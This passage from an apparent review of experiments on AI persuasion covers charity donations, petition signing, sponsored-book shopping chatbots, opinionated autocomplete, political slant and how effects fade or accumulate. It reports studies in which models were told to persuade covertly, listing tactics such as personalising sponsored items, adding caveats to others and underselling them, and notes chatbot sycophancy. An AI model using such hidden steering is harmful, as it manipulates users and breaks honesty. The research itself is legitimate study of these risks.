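These results suggest more about everyday users who ask about an issue than about those who do not. A person who asks whether rent control works may well receive several hundred words full of facts and read them attentively. This is close to the laboratory situation, so a biased answer could have a similar effect. If a person asks for a politer email to a landlord, the reply has room for perhaps one sentence on rent control. No condition in these experiments tested so few claims, and extending the curve from 12 claims down to one would be guesswork.

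People may not keep up long political discussions with AI outside a survey, a doubt that Hackenburg and colleagues call a "critical bottleneck". They likewise describe the conditions under which AI persuaded best in the 2026 contest as "demanding to reproduce outside a paid-survey context".

### Attitudes and actions

To see whether AI also changes what people do, Hackenburg and colleagues ran another experiment with 2,888 people. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding how much to give, they talked with an AI model, with a canvasser or, in the control group, with a chatbot about a neutral topic. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The researchers told the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

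People who had talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more. The AI increased both the share of people who gave anything and the amount that donors gave. The money was real, but it came from a small bonus that participants had received minutes earlier, and giving up part of that is easier than setting up a monthly payment from one's own account. The researchers offered participants a new bonus months later and could no longer detect an effect.

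In a separate pair of experiments, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. Participants' conversations with the models lasted about seven minutes. The researchers told the models to persuade people to sign without revealing that aim. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

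The conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, with 8,000 responses, and by 19.7 points in the second, with 9,950. It also made people more likely to direct a small donation to the organisation. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. A modest average change in support can therefore accompany a large change in how many people sign when presented with a petition. Because the two results use different units, they do not show that actions moved more than attitudes.

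The chatbots' effects on attitudes were only weakly related to their effects on signing. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Giving people facts about the issue worked well for changing attitudes but increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, the least of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the model choose among all the techniques increased it by 23.7.

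These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. The correlations are also imprecise. With only eight strategies, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and all eight had fairly similar effects on signing. Even so, across these strategies, how much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with how far their attitudes moved (0.85) and slightly negatively with signing. The evidence is therefore good that facts influence attitudes more than actions, but weaker that effects on attitudes and effects on actions are unrelated.

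A further analysis suggests a reason. The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. If the same holds in everyday use, an assistant could influence politics without changing many opinions, by prompting users who already agree with a cause to sign, donate or vote. A study that measured only attitudes would miss most of this influence.

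The prompt would still have to come when the user could act on it. In these experiments, the petition form appeared right after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the paid participants gave the AI a degree of "captive attention that may not characterise naturalistic encounters". They also note that signing a petition takes little effort, and that their results may not extend to harder choices such as whether to get vaccinated.

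## Experiments with casual, brief or task-centred chat

In the experiments described so far, researchers told participants what to discuss, and most participants had little else to do. Other researchers have kept random assignment but let people chat freely on a messaging app, concealed the persuasion, or given people another task, such as choosing a book or writing a post. Each of these experiments is closer to everyday use in one or two respects but otherwise resembles the usual survey experiment.

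### Free conversation on Telegram

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, used a more casual format. In their main experiment, 200 people answered five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether the state should tax foods high in saturated fat. Some then chatted in Hebrew on the messaging app Telegram with either another person or a GPT-4 bot. Others only read a paragraph on each question, from either a person or the bot. Afterwards, everyone answered the questions again.

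The chats had no fixed turns or length. Either side could send several messages in a row, and people stopped when they felt they had covered everything. The researchers gave the bot an invented name, a job and a random set of opinions, and a second model shortened its messages and matched them to the user's style. Participants knew whether their partner was a human or a bot. The conversations were still assigned, since the researchers chose the topics and required each conversation to cover five of them.

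In Havin and Kleinman's experiment, people changed 19.2% of their answers after chatting with a bot and 18.4% after reading paragraphs it wrote. They changed 23.6% after chatting with a person and 21.2% after reading paragraphs written by a person. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Havin and Kleinman conclude that bots persuade about as well as people and that chatting is little more persuasive than reading.

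The experiment is too small to establish either point. Each percentage comes from 250 answers by 50 people, so the margin of error on the difference between chat and text is at least 7 percentage points. A modest advantage for conversation, like the one in the large British experiments, could have gone undetected.

There was also no control group that discussed a neutral topic, so the 19.2% does not measure a persuasive effect. People changed their answers more often when their partner had initially disagreed with them than when the partner had agreed, which is better evidence of persuasion. This pattern was especially clear in the live chats, which hints that conversation was more persuasive than text after all.

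### When the chatbot changes its position

In a free conversation, the user can also influence the chatbot. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured influence in both directions. They gave each of 266 American adults a question from daily life, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a statement against their own view and could search the web. The other two groups chatted for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which started on the opposite side from the participant. In one of these two groups, GPT-4o also had personal details about the participant.

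On a five-point scale, people's ratings changed by an average of 0.75 points after reading a counterargument, 0.87 after an ordinary chat and 0.93 after a personalised one. The differences between these averages could easily be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues write that human opinions barely shifted, but because the comparison group also read a counterargument, the experiment shows only that chat had no detectable advantage over text. The averages also count changes in either direction, so random variation in ratings inflates them.

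GPT-4o changed its position more than the participants did. When the researchers asked it to rate its agreement after the conversation, its rating had shifted by 1.19 points in ordinary chats and 1.48 in personalised ones. Of 166 conversations, 89 ended with the two sides closer together mainly because the model had moved, and 36 mainly because the person had. The model started with a firm position, so it had more room to move towards the middle than away from it. But the result also fits sycophancy, the known tendency of chatbots to agree too readily with their users. A chatbot that gives up its position halfway through a conversation can do little to persuade the user after that, so an operator who wanted to change opinions in ordinary use would have to prevent this through instructions or training.

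### Shopping with a biased assistant

Both of these experiments gave people a controversial question to discuss. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instead asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book after the study. Software had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

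The experiment had five versions. The last column of the table shows how well participants detected the promotion. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing, and the column gives the average score.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
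| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. The neutral chatbot is the best baseline because it differs from the persuasive ones only in its instructions. Compared with that baseline, telling the model to persuade raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. Also telling it to hide the persuasion cut the increase to 14 points, about 60% less.

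That figure warrants some caution because the researchers tested the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the other three, on newly recruited people. But they tested those two versions at the same time, and the concealed chatbot did 15 points worse than the labelled one.

The transcripts suggest why. Chatbots that did not have to hide anything sold hard. They linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes, while they gave the other books caveats or a flat, brief description. The concealed chatbots did all of this less:

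- **Personalising:** chatbots tailored the description of sponsored books more often than that of other books, by 65 percentage points without concealment and 33 with it.
- **Adding caveats:** they attached warnings to the other books more often, by 55 points without concealment and 38 with it.
- **Underselling:** they described the other books flatly more often, by 42 points without concealment and 8 with it.

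The unrestricted chatbot also described sponsored books in 67 more words than other books, while the concealed chatbot used only 29 more. Salvi and colleagues estimate that differences in tactics and language together account for more than 90% of the gap in persuasiveness between the two. This estimate is correlational because the models adapted their tactics to each customer. It makes sense, though, that a chatbot could not disparage most of the catalogue and still look impartial.

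People valued the books they had been steered towards about as much as other participants valued theirs. When the researchers offered a dollar for the book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1 point in the search group.

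Choosing a book is a real action, so it is a more convincing outcome than a rating on a scale, but it is also easy to influence. Few people arrive with a firm view against a particular novel, and a shopper who asks for recommendations gives the chatbot a chance to promote a book in every reply. A chatbot used to change someone's mind about immigration would have neither advantage.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

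A writing assistant can influence people without holding a conversation. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The others used an editor in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The suggestions favoured social media for half of these people and criticised it for the other half. The task took about six minutes.

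People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, so the effect did not come only from accepting suggestions. Their attitudes in a later questionnaire shifted less than their writing did. Among people with the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effects on attitudes were 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

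*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 people in two experiments. In the first, participants wrote about standardised tests in schools while an assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of them. Their attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided. Showing another group the same arguments as a list before they wrote had a weaker effect. Even the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions seemed to shift their views, although people who refuse suggestions may differ from the control group in other ways.

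The second experiment covered four more political topics, including the death penalty and fracking. This time the researchers had measured participants' attitudes weeks in advance, and these again moved towards the assistant's side. Warning some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased made no detectable difference, nor did telling others straight afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to change the result of an election. An assistant could do this only if the shift lasted until election day and changed people's votes, and the experiments measured neither.

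Here people write arguments for the chatbot's side, so self-persuasion works in its favour, unlike in a structured debate. Williams-Ceci suggests that people might adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or have the assistant's arguments fresh in their minds. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

Interviews help explain how the suggestions get into the text. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a replay of their own writing session and asked what they had been thinking. Suggestions appeared just when people had stopped to work out their next point. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant said. People then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion, which was easier than coming up with an idea, and many accepted anything that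 did not contradict their views. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

Participants still felt in control, since they could delete anything they disliked. Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People were more likely to write about a topic if the assistant had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for the text people had accepted directly. The assistant therefore influenced which topics people wrote about as well as which side they took.

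The assistants in these experiments had instructions to take a side. Ordinary writing tools generally don't, but they may still slant text. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes tests in which nine models drafted or polished social media posts from human-written text, and reports that models can shift the opinions in such posts in one direction. Many users might not correct this. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults received AI-written paragraphs meant to express their own political views and were asked to edit them until they did. They made changes only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were minor. Both results concern what people publish under their own name, which may differ from what they come to believe.

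### Assistants with a political slant

A chatbot can also favour one side without being told to. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) first compared 43 models with American voters. When the models answered survey questions in the role of a voter, all 43 came out on the Democratic side. The researchers then randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. Some models had instructions to argue for one side, while others replied as they normally would.

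On average, voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, but only the instructed models had a detectable effect. They moved attitudes by over 10 points more than the uninstructed ones. The result for the uninstructed models was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

One possible reason is that little of a model's slant gets into its conversations. Aldahoul and colleagues had a panel of AI judges rate ChatGPT's answers to real political questions, and the judges classed about 81% as neutral. However, *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) cites an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people who interacted with a politically biased model tended to adopt its opinions and make decisions to match. Still, the contrast between instructed and uninstructed models suggests that the operator's intentions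 matter much more than the leanings a model picks up in training.

### Fewer arguments or less resistance

Casual chat might persuade less than a dense conversation because it contains fewer arguments, or it might persuade more because people who are shopping or writing are not on their guard. The shopping experiment comes closest to testing which effect is larger. Customers of the concealed chatbot had less reason to be suspicious than customers who saw "Sponsored" labels, but they also got a weaker sales pitch. They chose sponsored books less often, so the weaker pitch had a larger effect than the lower suspicion. This agrees with the earlier finding that AI was less persuasive when researchers made its replies short and slow.

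More text is not always more persuasive, however. Neither the Telegram chats nor the ten-minute conversations with GPT-4o had a detectable advantage over a short written statement. Jiang and colleagues found that changes of stance became rarer as a conversation went on, which suggests that a brief chat could have much of the effect of a long one. In the writing experiments, short phrases that appeared as people typed had more effect than a full list of the same arguments, so a few words may be enough if they arrive while a person is deciding what to say.

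The best evidence that resistance matters comes from *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). In the experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, with ChatGPT, which gave three short replies. Among people who received no warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party and that the head of OpenAI had ties to the other party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The people who read this warning also wrote more and argued back more. Every group talked with a persuasive chatbot, so part of the 1.20-point drop may be ordinary fluctuation. If so, the warning removed more than 28% of the true effect.

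A general warning that AI systems can be biased made no detectable difference. The "Sponsored" labels had little effect on shoppers, and warnings had none on people who used the writing assistant. So knowing that a chatbot is biased does not seem to be enough to make people resist it. They resist more when they believe it sides with their political opponents. Even distrust may not prevent persuasion. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people prepare with a chatbot for a discussion with another person. Those whose chatbot always disagreed with them trusted it less than others trusted theirs, but changed their opinions the most.

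These results suggest that content matters more than whether people are on guard. Lack of suspicion probably does not explain even the writing experiments, because warnings did not weaken the effect. A more likely explanation is that people wrote the arguments themselves. But people may be more wary of politics than of book recommendations, and nobody has yet compared the same political remark, in the same casual chat, with and without a warning that it comes from the other side.

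All of these experiments were also short, and most participants took part for money. The 2023 writing task paid $1.50 for six minutes, and the shopping task paid $2 for about eleven. More importantly, the chatbot's bias always concerned the subject participants were already working on. People writing about school tests saw suggestions about school tests, and people who wanted a book heard about books. Velez and colleagues' chatbot, which was tested over eight weeks, instead had to bring up rent control while helping with, for example, an email to a landlord.

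## Follow-ups and repeated sessions

Almost every effect described so far comes from a rating that people gave within minutes of a single conversation. In everyday use, weeks may pass between a conversation and a vote or purchase, and most people will have talked with the chatbot again in the meantime. Researchers investigate the delay and the repeated conversations with two kinds of study, both often called longitudinal.

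In a follow-up, researchers ask people for their opinion again weeks or months after one persuasive conversation, to measure how long its effect lasts. In a repeated-session study, people talk with a chatbot many times and answer questions along the way, which can show whether its influence grows with use. Even a ten-month follow-up measures the effect of only one conversation, and a study of daily chats over a month doesn't show what effect remains after the chats stop.

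### One conversation, measured again later

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the first of their 2025 British experiments after one month. By then, GPT-4o's persuasive effect was 36% of its immediate size for participants' first chat and 42% for their second.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured attitudes immediately and again after five weeks. They randomly assigned 5,198 people to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watch a three-minute video of a teacher, or watch an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that immigrants living illegally in the United States should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved attitudes by 0.363 points immediately and 0.206 points after five weeks, meaning 57% of its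 effect remained. The teacher video's effect faded at almost the same rate, from 0.349 to 0.196 points, with 56% remaining. The margin of error on the chatbot's 57% runs from roughly 40% to 75%, so chance may explain part of the gap between this result and the British one.

The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations (median ten), Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants the same questions again, and 2,782 people answered. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

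AI had kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%, but this does not show that persuasion by AI lasts longer. The true remaining human effect could be as high as 1.9 points, about a quarter of the original. Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that AI kept at least as large a share as the humans did. They had some reason to expect AI to keep a smaller share, because long, rapid messages may leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster.

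They also argue that an effect that survives for months is unlikely to come from participants who answered carelessly or told the researchers what they wanted to hear. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it applies less to the 11 points that disappeared, which could reflect some answers of this kind as well as real changes of opinion that faded.

Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer than changes in opinions on policy. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, followed people for two months after conversations meant to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, and reported a lasting reduction in belief. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so someone who has learned that a key piece of evidence for it is false has a reason not to return to it, whereas someone who has heard a good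 case for lower college fees may soon hear a good case against them.

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, measured participants' attitudes again one, seven and eighteen weeks after they talked with a GPT-3.5 chatbot about free trade or a legal market in kidneys. The chatbot used one of four approaches: arguments about consequences, arguments about moral duties, emotional appeals, or stories. All four changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes were still there after a week. At seven weeks only the stories still had a detectable effect, but at eighteen weeks there was a detectable change across all participants together. This can happen because four small effects can each be too uncertain to detect on their own but detectable when combined. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but remembering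 the argument accurately made no difference.

Some shorter follow-ups found little or no fading:

- **Refugees:** Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, had a chatbot lead British participants through a refugee's journey in the first person. Compared with a chat about cats and dogs, this raised willingness to support refugees by 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, and by 5.9 points two weeks later. Support for refugee policies was 7.6 points higher at first and 9.6 points higher after two weeks.
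- **Intellectual humility:** In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 people, a conversation with AI made participants readier to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was the same size two weeks later.
- **Moral judgements:** *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts that were still present after 14 to 16 days, among only 47 people.

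Two weeks is too short to show much about how long an effect lasts. If an effect halved every 24 days, as the better of the two one-month British figures implies, 67% of it would remain after 14 days, and in a small study that could easily look like no loss at all. Neither of the later figures in the refugee experiment was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so the effect could have lasted completely or mostly disappeared. Humility is also a general habit of mind, and it may change differently over time than an opinion about rent control does.

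One advantage of the refugee experiment was that Bashardoust and colleagues did not ask about participants' attitudes before the conversation. In most studies, people answer the same question two or three times, and some may repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent, which would make an effect look more durable than it is. This is a bigger worry after two weeks than after ten months, when few people will remember which number they chose.

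### How fast the effect fades

The simplest assumption is that an effect loses the same proportion of itself every week. It then has a half-life, the time in which it falls by half:

share remaining = 0.5^(time ÷ half-life)

Rearranging gives the half-life that each follow-up implies:

half-life = time × log(0.5) ÷ log(share remaining)

For a share of 36% after 30 days, this is 30 × 0.693 ÷ 1.022, or about 20 days. The other follow-ups give different answers:

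| Follow-up | Time since the conversation | Share remaining | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 British experiment, first chat | 1 month | 36% | 20 days |
| 2025 British experiment, second chat | 1 month | 42% | 24 days |
| Chen and colleagues, chatbot | 5 weeks | 57% | 43 days |
| 2026 contest, AI | 10 months (median) | 14% | 107 days |

No single constant rate of decay fits both the one-month and ten-month results in this table. With a half-life of 24 days, an effect of 12.9 points would fall to about 0.002 points after ten months, yet Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9. With a half-life of 107 days, 82% of an effect would remain after one month, about twice what they found in 2025. The mismatch remains even at the bottom of the ten-month figure's margin of error, 0.4 points, which still implies a half-life of about 60 days. If everybody had answered after five months instead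 of a median of ten, the 14% of the effect that remained would imply a half-life of 54 days.

One explanation is that a conversation has two effects, one that fades quickly and one that fades slowly. Suppose that 80% of the immediate effect has a half-life of two weeks and the other 20% a half-life of two years. With time in months:

share remaining = 0.8 × 0.5^(time ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5^(time ÷ 24)

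This gives 39% after one month and 15% after ten, close to both British results. It also fits Zaller's account of how people answer survey questions, since most of the chatbot's arguments would no longer come to mind after a few weeks. A minority of people may have changed their view more thoroughly, or everyone may have kept one or two of the arguments.

Other numbers would fit about as well. For example, 15% of the effect could be permanent while the rest fades with a half-life of 17 days. Two measurements aren't enough to determine how large the slow-fading part is or how slowly it fades.

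Differences between the studies could also explain the mismatch. The 2026 conversations were longer than those of 2025, used newer models and covered issues the debaters had chosen. If fuller conversations have more lasting effects, the 2026 effect may have been well above 40% after one month and could then have faded at a fairly steady rate. Chen and colleagues' higher figure shows that durability at about a month varies between studies. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would have to measure the effect of the same conversations at several points over a year.

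The two-part curve gives 24% of the effect remaining after two months, and Chen and colleagues' half-life gives 37%. Both are lower than the 50% in the invented example of the drinks tax. Timing therefore matters a good deal for a political campaign. A conversation a month before an election would keep roughly 36% to 57% of its effect until polling day, while one in the last week would keep most of it.

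### People who do not come back

Follow-up surveys cover only the participants who return. About 66% of Chen and colleagues' participants completed the second survey, as did about 69% of those in the 2026 attitude experiments. In the refugee experiment, 94% returned, probably partly because the gap was only two weeks.

Dropout can bias a follow-up result if different kinds of people leave each group, whereas random dropout only makes the result less precise. If participants who resented the chatbot's arguments were less likely to return, the remaining members of the AI group would tend to be those who had liked the arguments more, and the effect measured at follow-up would be too large.

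Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the immediate and later effects in the same re-surveyed conversations, so the fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points can't come from a change in who was answering. The 12.9 points are close to the 13 to 14 points in the full sample, which suggests that the people who returned had at first moved about as far as everyone else. Return rates were similar in the AI and human groups, and AI's lead over the humans held when the researchers reweighted the data and made pessimistic assumptions about the missing participants.

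These checks support AI's lead over human persuaders more directly than they support the remaining effect of 1.9 points, which comes from a comparison with the control group. A one-point bias would be small relative to the immediate effect of 12.9 points, but it would be about half of the effect that remained. The researchers also did not preregister the follow-up, although they had preregistered the main experiments. We can safely conclude that most of the effect had gone, but exactly how much was left is less certain.

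### Trust and closeness over repeated sessions

Most research with repeated sessions concerns how people feel about the chatbot. These feelings may affect persuasion, but they are a different outcome from a change of opinion.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. The chatbot received no background information about one group, summaries of earlier sessions for a second, and a profile based on a long questionnaire for a third. After each session, participants rated how close they felt to the chatbot, how competent and useful it was, and how willing they were to take its advice.

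All four ratings rose over the five days. Closeness went up by about 0.15 points per session from an average of about 4, and willingness to take advice by 0.08. Personalisation made no difference to closeness, competence or usefulness. It lowered willingness to take advice in the first session, although this gap with the ordinary chatbot later narrowed for the group with questionnaire profiles. The chatbots with memory had no earlier sessions to remember on the first day, so the researchers suspect that the instructions to personalise caused the difference, rather than knowledge of the user.

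Repetition therefore seems to have mattered more than personalisation, but the evidence for repetition's effect is weaker. Akbulut and colleagues assigned personalisation at random, but every participant had five sessions, so there was no comparison group that chatted less. The rise over time could partly reflect the order of the topics or growing familiarity with the rating scales. The researchers also analysed only people who completed all five days. Just under 10% dropped out, but those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave. The researchers did not ask the chatbot to persuade participants.

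Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, in which 2,028 British adults chatted with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model friendlier or colder with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to its internal activity. Each participant got one of five versions, ranging from one that avoided any relationship to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and confided in the user. Half of the participants discussed their emotional wellbeing, and the other half discussed British policy debates.

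The friendlier versions made people more attached. On 100-point scales, their users felt about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended than users of the colder versions, and relied on the chatbot about 3 points more. Across all versions, sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week, but the feeling of being connected and understood fell by nearly as much. The friendlier versions' lead in how engaging they were shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

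The falling sense of connection seems to contradict the rising closeness in the five-day study. The studies used different topics and models, which may explain the difference, or closeness may grow during the first few days and then decline. Kirk and colleagues asked about connection only at the end of each week, so they would have missed an early rise. Either way, the five-day trend doesn't show that people's trust in an assistant keeps growing over months of use. Ratings of helpfulness, which may matter more than warmth when somebody asks about rent control, stayed level throughout the month.

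Memory of earlier conversations again had little effect on most outcomes. Neither study supports the theory that an assistant persuades better once it knows its user, though neither tested it directly.

Kirk and colleagues found that after a month, users of the friendlier versions believed more strongly than users of the colder ones that AI systems really are conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered the same question about a month later. In that study, the difference was about 1 point and could easily have been due to chance. It looks as if only repeated contact can change this belief, which is also how Kirk and colleagues interpret the results.

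A simpler explanation may be timing. People in the long study answered at the end of their last session, while those with a single session answered a month after theirs. A single chat may have shifted the belief by several points at first, with the shift then fading, as it does in political persuasion. This result therefore can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of recency. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to the studies.

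In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion chatbot called Day, which had a conversational goal that the researchers did not reveal until the interviews afterwards. The goals concerned the conversation itself, such as whether to dig deeper or change the subject, and not the participants' opinions. Persistent questions made some people feel pushed, and sudden changes of topic gave the impression that the chatbot was taking over. With so few participants, the study is only a hint that users may notice when an assistant keeps steering towards one subject, even if they do not know why it does so.

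### Opinions over repeated sessions

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes the main source of data on opinions over several sessions, a University of Trento project of the same name. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations. Software assigned each person one of four models and one topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) for all four conversations. Participants began by writing at least 50 words about their position. The model, instructed to point out fallacies and never let the user change the subject, replied in about 100 words at a time.

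After each session, participants rated from 1 to 100 how strongly they still held their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. They also said how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed these ratings in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. Most people's conviction stayed near the level they had reported after the first session, and those who began very sure of their arguments rarely became unsure. Reports of changed views varied more and were higher among people who trusted AI more. The researchers interpret these reports as a sense of having been influenced, which someone can have while keeping the same opinion, rather than as a measure of lasting change.

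The title of their paper overstates what the design can show. Every participant talked with an AI model, so there is no control group for measuring a persuasive effect. The association between trust and reported change could mean that trusting people are easier to persuade, or only that they are more willing to say a conversation affected them. The models were not instructed to persuade people to take a particular side, and the chat page offered participants ready-made ways to challenge what the model wrote. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered ended up in the data, so the sample is made up of unusually patient people.

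The central finding is also hard to interpret because the researchers recorded conviction after each conversation but not before the first. The ratings would be flat over four sessions if the conversations had no effect, or if the first weakened people's convictions and the next three stopped them from recovering. Those outcomes are very different for an operator who wants to change opinions.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) suggests that a chatbot's persuasive effect may have grown over four weeks of repeated sessions. In each session, participants judged whether pieces of information were true, first alone, then with a chatbot that tried to correct their mistakes, and then alone again on new items. They were much more accurate with the chatbot, but their accuracy in the final, unassisted part fell from week to week.

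Both trends could come from people learning to rely on the chatbot, which would make them follow its corrections more readily and also get worse at judging alone. They would then be easier to mislead if the chatbot were wrong. But each session had new items, so the results show a growing readiness to follow the chatbot in the moment, not that a person's opinion on one question moved further with each conversation.

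The repeated-session studies therefore measured quite different things:

| Study | Sessions | Attitude or belief | Feelings about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Daily for five days | None that the chatbot argued about | Closeness, competence, usefulness, willingness to take advice |
| Kirk and colleagues | Every weekday for four weeks | Belief that AI is conscious; support for a policy before and after each policy chat | Attachment, reliance, liking, helpfulness |
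| Carrillo and colleagues | Weekly for four weeks | Conviction and self-reported change, after each chat only | How human the chatbot seemed |
| *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* | Over four weeks | Whether new pieces of information were true | Growing reliance, inferred from unassisted accuracy |

### Whether persuasion accumulates

None of these studies shows whether persuasion on one issue adds up over repeated conversations. This matters because fading and repetition work against each other, and the outcome depends heavily on the part of the effect that fades slowly.

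Suppose that a chatbot argues for the drinks tax once a month, that each conversation adds 10 points, and that each addition then fades independently of the others. If 39% of every addition remains after a month and the rate is constant, the total just after a conversation approaches a ceiling:

10 × (1 + 0.39 + 0.39² + …) = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.39) ≈ 16 points

Four conversations produce nearly all of that, and further ones only maintain it. With the two-part curve, the slow-fading part of each conversation's effect is still there when the next conversation takes place, so the total after twelve monthly conversations would be about 31 points and still rising. Both curves leave 39% of the effect after one month, so a follow-up at that point can't distinguish between them.

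Both totals are probably too high, because later conversations would add less than the first. Some people might also become irritated and argue back. But later conversations could slow the fading of earlier persuasion by making old arguments easier to recall, even if they persuade nobody further.

A direct test would randomly assign people to have either one conversation or several on the same issue, and measure both groups equally long after their last conversation. Kirk and colleagues' policy chats come close, since the model argued for one side and participants rated their support before and after. But participants chose from 25 topics each time, so the ratings are better suited to testing whether people become harder to persuade with practice than whether repeated arguments for one policy add up. Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on repeated conversations, as do Bashardoust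 and colleagues. Velez and colleagues tracked opinion on a single policy, with a control group, while people used a chatbot for their own purposes for eight weeks.

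## The eight-week field experiment

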